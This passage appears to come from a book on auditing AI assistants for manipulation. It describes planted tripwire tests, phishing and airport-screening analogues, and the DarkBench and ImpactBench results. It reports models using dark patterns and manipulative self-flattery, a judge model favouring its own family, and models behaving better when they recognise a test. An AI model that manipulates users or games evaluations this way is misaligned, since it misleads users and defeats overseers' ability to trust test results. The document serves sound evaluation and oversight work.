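Withholding advice harms people if the advice is good. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. Clinicians without the tool handled 18,990 visits, so by that estimate it could have prevented roughly 1,000 diagnostic errors in their group. The later trial suggests that many such errors make no difference to patients within two weeks, but the clinics could not have known that beforehand.

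An auditor can reduce this drawback by hiding the advice less often. But if the purchasing office hides it for 10% of orders instead of half, it needs nearly three times as many orders in total to measure the same difference as precisely. The office could also exclude orders where a mistake would be dangerous, but it would then learn nothing about the assistant's influence on the decisions that matter most.

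Or the manager could choose a supplier first, then see the AI's advice and decide whether to switch. The manager still benefits from good advice, and the company gets a choice with and without the AI for every order. But people may defend an answer they have already committed to, so the audit could understate the assistant's influence in normal use, when the manager reads the recommendation first.

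## Tripwire scenarios with known answers

A decision audit can show that an assistant changes what people choose, but the auditor often has no agreed right answer to judge those choices by. A tripwire scenario provides one, because the tester invents a case, decides the correct response in advance and slips the case in among real ones.

A tripwire scenario can test either the AI or the people who use it. To test the store's assistant, the tester poses as a shopper, knowing that the warehouse holds forty dishwashers, and records whether the assistant claims a shortage. To test the purchasing manager, the tester puts an invented deadline into an order summary and records whether the manager questions it. A company needs both tests because the assistant may behave worse after an update, and the manager is supposed to notice if it does.

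### Planting a false deadline

The manager's test takes six steps:

1. Choose a tactic that could plausibly occur and would do damage if it worked. Here, the summary will claim that a supplier's offer ends at five o'clock.
2. Fix the right answer. The supplier's email mentions no deadline, so the manager should question the claim or hold the order.
3. Plant the case in ordinary work, in the usual format and at a random time.
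4. Record whether the manager approves the order, questions it or reports it.
5. Prevent real harm. The software has to stop the planted order before it reaches the supplier, even if the manager approves it.
6. Tell the manager afterward what happened, and ask what they noticed.

A manager who approved the order may have found the deadline odd and let it pass, as many people in the choice blindness experiments did with swapped photographs. Without the conversation afterward, the tester would conclude that this manager had noticed nothing.

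Someone other than the author should check that the case contains the intended manipulation. In the barking dog experiment, software generated the chatbot's wording around scripted tactics, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues had human coders check whether the tactics had appeared. The coders mostly, but not always, agreed with the script. The tester also needs a record of how the manager treats ordinary orders, since a manager who questions everything would catch every planted deadline.

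The timing of tests matters too, because colleagues warn each other. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a company that sent its staff fake phishing emails for a year. The first emails went out before any training to provide a baseline. After that, the company varied the timing within each month and never sent anyone the same template twice.

### Fictional guns in real luggage

In 2000 the FAA was introducing software to add pictures of guns and other threats to the X-ray images airport screeners examine, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Many airports now use this method, called threat image projection, on 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

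The fictional threats also serve as practice. Real bombs are extremely rare in hand luggage, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these planted images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who were one standard deviation better at finding the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

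But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. One reason may be that some of the planted images look fake. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners thought about a third of an airport's planted images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method.

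Screeners also found a growing share of the planted images over the four years. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognize old images, since the airport had to replace only some of the images each year. Buser and colleagues could not tell which. A purchasing office that kept reusing its five o'clock deadline would have the same problem.

Workload also affects the results. A study described in the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss aviation-security research center, found that busy screeners began to miss more planted images after ten minutes, and that their performance then worsened faster (CASRA, 2018). Tests on a quiet morning would therefore overstate the vigilance of a manager who approves most orders in a rush at the end of the day.

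### Phishing emails from the employer

Phishing resembles manipulation by an assistant more closely than a gun in a suitcase does, because a phishing email is written to persuade its reader. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a study in which a large company sent fake phishing emails to 14,773 employees over 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious messages. Employees who used computers for a wide range of tasks reported 22% of the fake emails they received, while those who worked mainly in one specialized program reported 7.6%.

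Only 6% of employees who fell for an email, for example by typing in a password, reported it immediately. These employees saw no page explaining the trick, so they had to work out for themselves what had happened. The figure is one of the few direct measurements of how often people report a deception that has just worked on them. Some of the other 94% may have realized later, or realized at once but felt too embarrassed to report it.

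The button was still very useful to the company. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 people in a firm of 1,000 received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Over five months, reports of genuine phishing pointed to 252 large campaigns. This supports the earlier objection that a safety office may need only one alert target, at least when the deceiver sends everyone nearly the same message.

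Employers often show a training page to anyone who clicks in these tests. In the same trial, a random half of the employees got such a page. They went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 for the other half. The training may have given people a false sense of security. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe.

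A later trial found a small benefit. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of a Californian health system for eight months. Employees in the training groups clicked on phishing links 1.7 percentage points less often than a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than 10 seconds. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish a lesson may already be more careful.

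*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 192,840 fake emails sent to university staff. Staff clicked on 12.5% and reported 5.6%. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase largely disappeared when the page urged people to report suspicious emails or explained how such emails exploit emotions and mental shortcuts.

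A manager who fails to notice that a deadline was planted, and then glances at a web page about pressure tactics, will probably not improve much. But the company can still use the tests to measure how often managers miss these tactics.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Suppose the purchasing office plants 40 invented deadlines over a year and the managers flag 6, or 15%. Over the same year they also report 12 genuine cases, which investigators confirm. If the managers flag genuine cases at the same rate, those 12 are about 15% of the total:

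estimated events = confirmed reports / share of planted cases flagged = 12 / 0.15 = 80

So about 68 events went unreported. The calculation doesn't require the office to know whether managers failed to notice those cases or noticed them and kept quiet, because the 15% already includes both. It does assume that managers are as likely to notice and report a genuine case as a planted one. If genuine cases are less noticeable, the estimate rises quickly:

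| Noticeability of genuine cases | Share that managers flag | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|
| Same as planted cases | 15% | 80 |
| Half | 7.5% | 160 |
| One tenth | 1.5% | 800 |

At the airport, planted images were easier to find than real items, so a miss rate estimated from them would have been too low. Tests for manipulation may have the same bias, because an author who writes a case to have a clear right answer may also make it clearer than anything a real assistant would produce.

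The choice of test cases can greatly change the result. In the trial by Ho and colleagues, 1.8% of employees clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. A tester could make the same staff look careful or careless by choosing one email or the other. The medium also matters. Verizon (2026) reports a 40% higher median click rate for simulated phishing by phone, such as voice calls and texts, than for the comparison group, so results from email may not carry over to a chat with an assistant.

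Chance adds more uncertainty. If managers flagged 6 of 40 planted cases, their true flagging rate might be anywhere from 5.7% to 29.8%, which would put the number of events between about 40 and 210. If they flagged 60 of 400, the range would narrow to roughly 65 to 105, but 400 planted orders a year would take up a lot of their time.

The average can also hide differences between people. In Hydari and colleagues' data, staff who had reported one fake email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. If one purchasing office flagged 28% of planted cases and another flagged 2%, the average would be 15%. Twelve genuine reports would then imply about 43 events if they all came from the first office, but 600 if they all came from the second. The company should therefore make a separate estimate for each office, though each would rest on fewer planted cases.

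If the company mixed planted and genuine cases and asked outsiders to find both, to compare how noticeable they are, the planted cases would look more realistic than they are. The genuine cases on file are mostly ones that somebody noticed, so they are probably easier to spot than the rest. An estimate of 80 is best read as a rough figure for events that resemble the planted ones, excluding subtler manipulation that no manager would ever flag.

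### Posing as a customer

Testing the assistant is a form of mystery shopping, in which someone poses as an ordinary customer and records how the staff behave. The airport's covert tests worked similarly. After each one, the quality-control team reviewed the X-ray image to judge how hard the item had been to find, and discussed the result with the screeners. Difficulty strongly affected whether screeners found the item.

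A mystery shopper at the dishwasher store would bring a script and the warehouse's stock figures. The tester could return as a hesitant buyer, a wealthy one and one who asks directly how many machines are left. The tester would have to repeat each visit many times, since one honest answer proves little. Software can now play the shopper, which makes thousands of visits affordable. Researchers have built large collections of similar tests for AI models.

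*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early set of tripwire scenarios, contained 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of dark pattern, such as favoring the developer's own products or acting like a friend to keep the user talking. One group asked the model to correct the grammar of an opinion, so the judges could compare its answer with the original sentence. The model failed if it had changed the meaning.

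The 14 models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed the dark pattern in 48% of their answers on average. That figure covers more than manipulation of the user, because one of the six categories was harmful content that the user had asked for, such as an essay recommending starvation diets. Each test was a single exchange, so it could not capture pressure that builds over a conversation.

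Three AI models judged the answers, and three people labeled 1,680 of them as a check. The AI judges agreed almost perfectly with the people on harmful content, with a kappa of at least 0.90, but one judge's kappa for flattery was only 0.27. Kran and colleagues also found signs that a judge from Google's Gemini family was lenient toward other Gemini models when checking answers for favoritism toward a company's own products.

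### Longer tests with a simulated user

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), tests models in conversations of up to six exchanges. An AI model plays a teenager or an adult with a problem and pushes the tested model toward a mistake at set points, for instance by demanding a direct answer. A judge model then decides whether a particular behavior occurred, without being told whether that behavior counts as good or bad. The test suite covers 809 behaviors, 460 desirable and 349 undesirable.

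In 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behavior 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable one 53.1% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, avoided 68.4% of undesirable behaviors, and the worst, DeepSeek V4 Flash, avoided 29.8%. Many of the tests concern matters such as teaching or medical advice, so these are not scores for manipulation, though some tests come close to it. In one conversation, a user complained that their sister had not listened. When the user pressed for a comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

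When the judge graded the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time in 82.5% of them. On a smaller set reviewed by several outside experts, it agreed with the majority of the experts in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.67). But the experts often disagreed with each other. On the most contentious of the four behaviors that several of them rated, any two experts gave the same answer only 44% of the time. This disagreement about the right answer limits how accurate the judge can be.

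The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. It ranked second, just behind GPT-5.6 Terra from the same company. Both positions may be accurate, but given the favoritism in DarkBench, a second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

Every model scored zero on avoiding undesirable behavior in one group of tests. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to recheck the scoring rules before they blame the models. They also warn that the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult.

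According to *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), manipulation rates varied so much between prompts and scenarios that a test in one environment would miss the main pattern. The highest rates occurred only when the instructions explicitly gave the model permission. A general benchmark therefore can't replace a test of the store's own assistant, using the store's instructions and several kinds of shopper.

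### When the model recognizes the test

AI models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their simulated users realistic and searched the chats for leaked instructions, but they could not determine how often models recognized the test in their conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it ordinarily behaves.

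Suppose the store's assistant invents a shortage in 10% of real chats but never in a test it recognizes, and it recognizes 80% of tests. In 1,000 tests it would invent a shortage about 20 times, so the tester would report a rate of 2%.

A perfect score is even harder to interpret, because the tester usually doesn't know how many scenarios the assistant recognized as tests. If it passed all 100 and recognized none, the tester can be 95% confident that it invents shortages less than about 3% of the time. If it recognized 80, only the other 20 show how it normally behaves, and that limit rises to about 14%. If it recognized all 100, the score is no evidence of how it treats real shoppers.

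A model that recognizes a test could also look worse, if it plays the part the test seems to call for. A failed test is still worth investigating, because an assistant that invents a shortage for a pretend shopper is at least capable of doing so for a real one.

The tester can make the assistant less likely to recognize a test by basing scenarios on real chats, and can look for signs of recognition by comparing the tests with ordinary use. If the assistant never invents a shortage in 1,000 tests, but stock records contradict its claims of a shortage in 2% of comparable real chats, it can probably tell when it is being tested.

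### What staff and shoppers will accept

People can't consent to a specific surprise test without spoiling the surprise, but they can know that tests take place. Employees in Ho and colleagues' trial knew that their employer sent fake phishing emails, though not when, and the employer had assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. The debriefing was less thorough, because employees who clicked learned what had happened if they got a training page, but those in the control group saw only the error message.

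Some airports reward or penalize screeners according to how many planted images they find, and European rules require extra training for those who score too low. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability when results have consequences for individuals, which by their figures would take an average of about 214 planted images per screener. If purchasing orders varied as much as X-ray images do, a manager who received one planted order a month would need almost 18 years to reach that number. The company could learn something about its managers as a group much sooner, but it should not discipline anyone over two missed deadlines.

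Tests can also wear people out. Ho and colleagues cite research linking phishing tests to stress and to fatigue from too many warnings. Lain and colleagues found no decline in reporting over 15 months, but each employee received only a handful of fake emails. A manager who sees a planted case every day may start flagging everything.

Feedback can also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that it added nothing. Similarly, a manager who questions a deadline and learns that it wasn't a test might relax and approve the order. The company could avoid this by having someone check every flagged order before revealing whether it was planted.

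Shoppers are harder to test fairly than employees. Planting a false shortage in a real customer's chat manipulates that customer. The store could instead recruit volunteers who agree to occasional tests, and it could cancel any resulting purchases. But people who expect tests will probably be more alert than other shoppers and flag a larger share of the planted cases, which would make the estimate of missed events too low.

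### Manipulation nobody thought to plant

Testers can plant only the kinds of manipulation they can imagine. Kran and colleagues derived their dark patterns mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, and they acknowledge that other businesses may produce different ones. Six exchanges are too few to test whether an assistant gradually wins someone's trust over months. A tester who scripted the sales pitch in the book experiment would probably have included lavish praise, but might not have thought to describe the other books flatly.

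The tester could avoid this by giving the assistant an aim instead of planting a sentence, as the book experiment did. In a simulated purchasing task, the tester could instruct the assistant to favor a randomly chosen supplier, let it find its own methods, and then ask the managers which supplier it was promoting. But as in a decision audit, no single approval would be clearly wrong, so the tester would need many more orders.

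The tester would still have to think of the aim. For example, an assistant might have learned to prefer suppliers whose emails are easy to summarize, and a test built around secret payments from suppliers would not reveal that preference.
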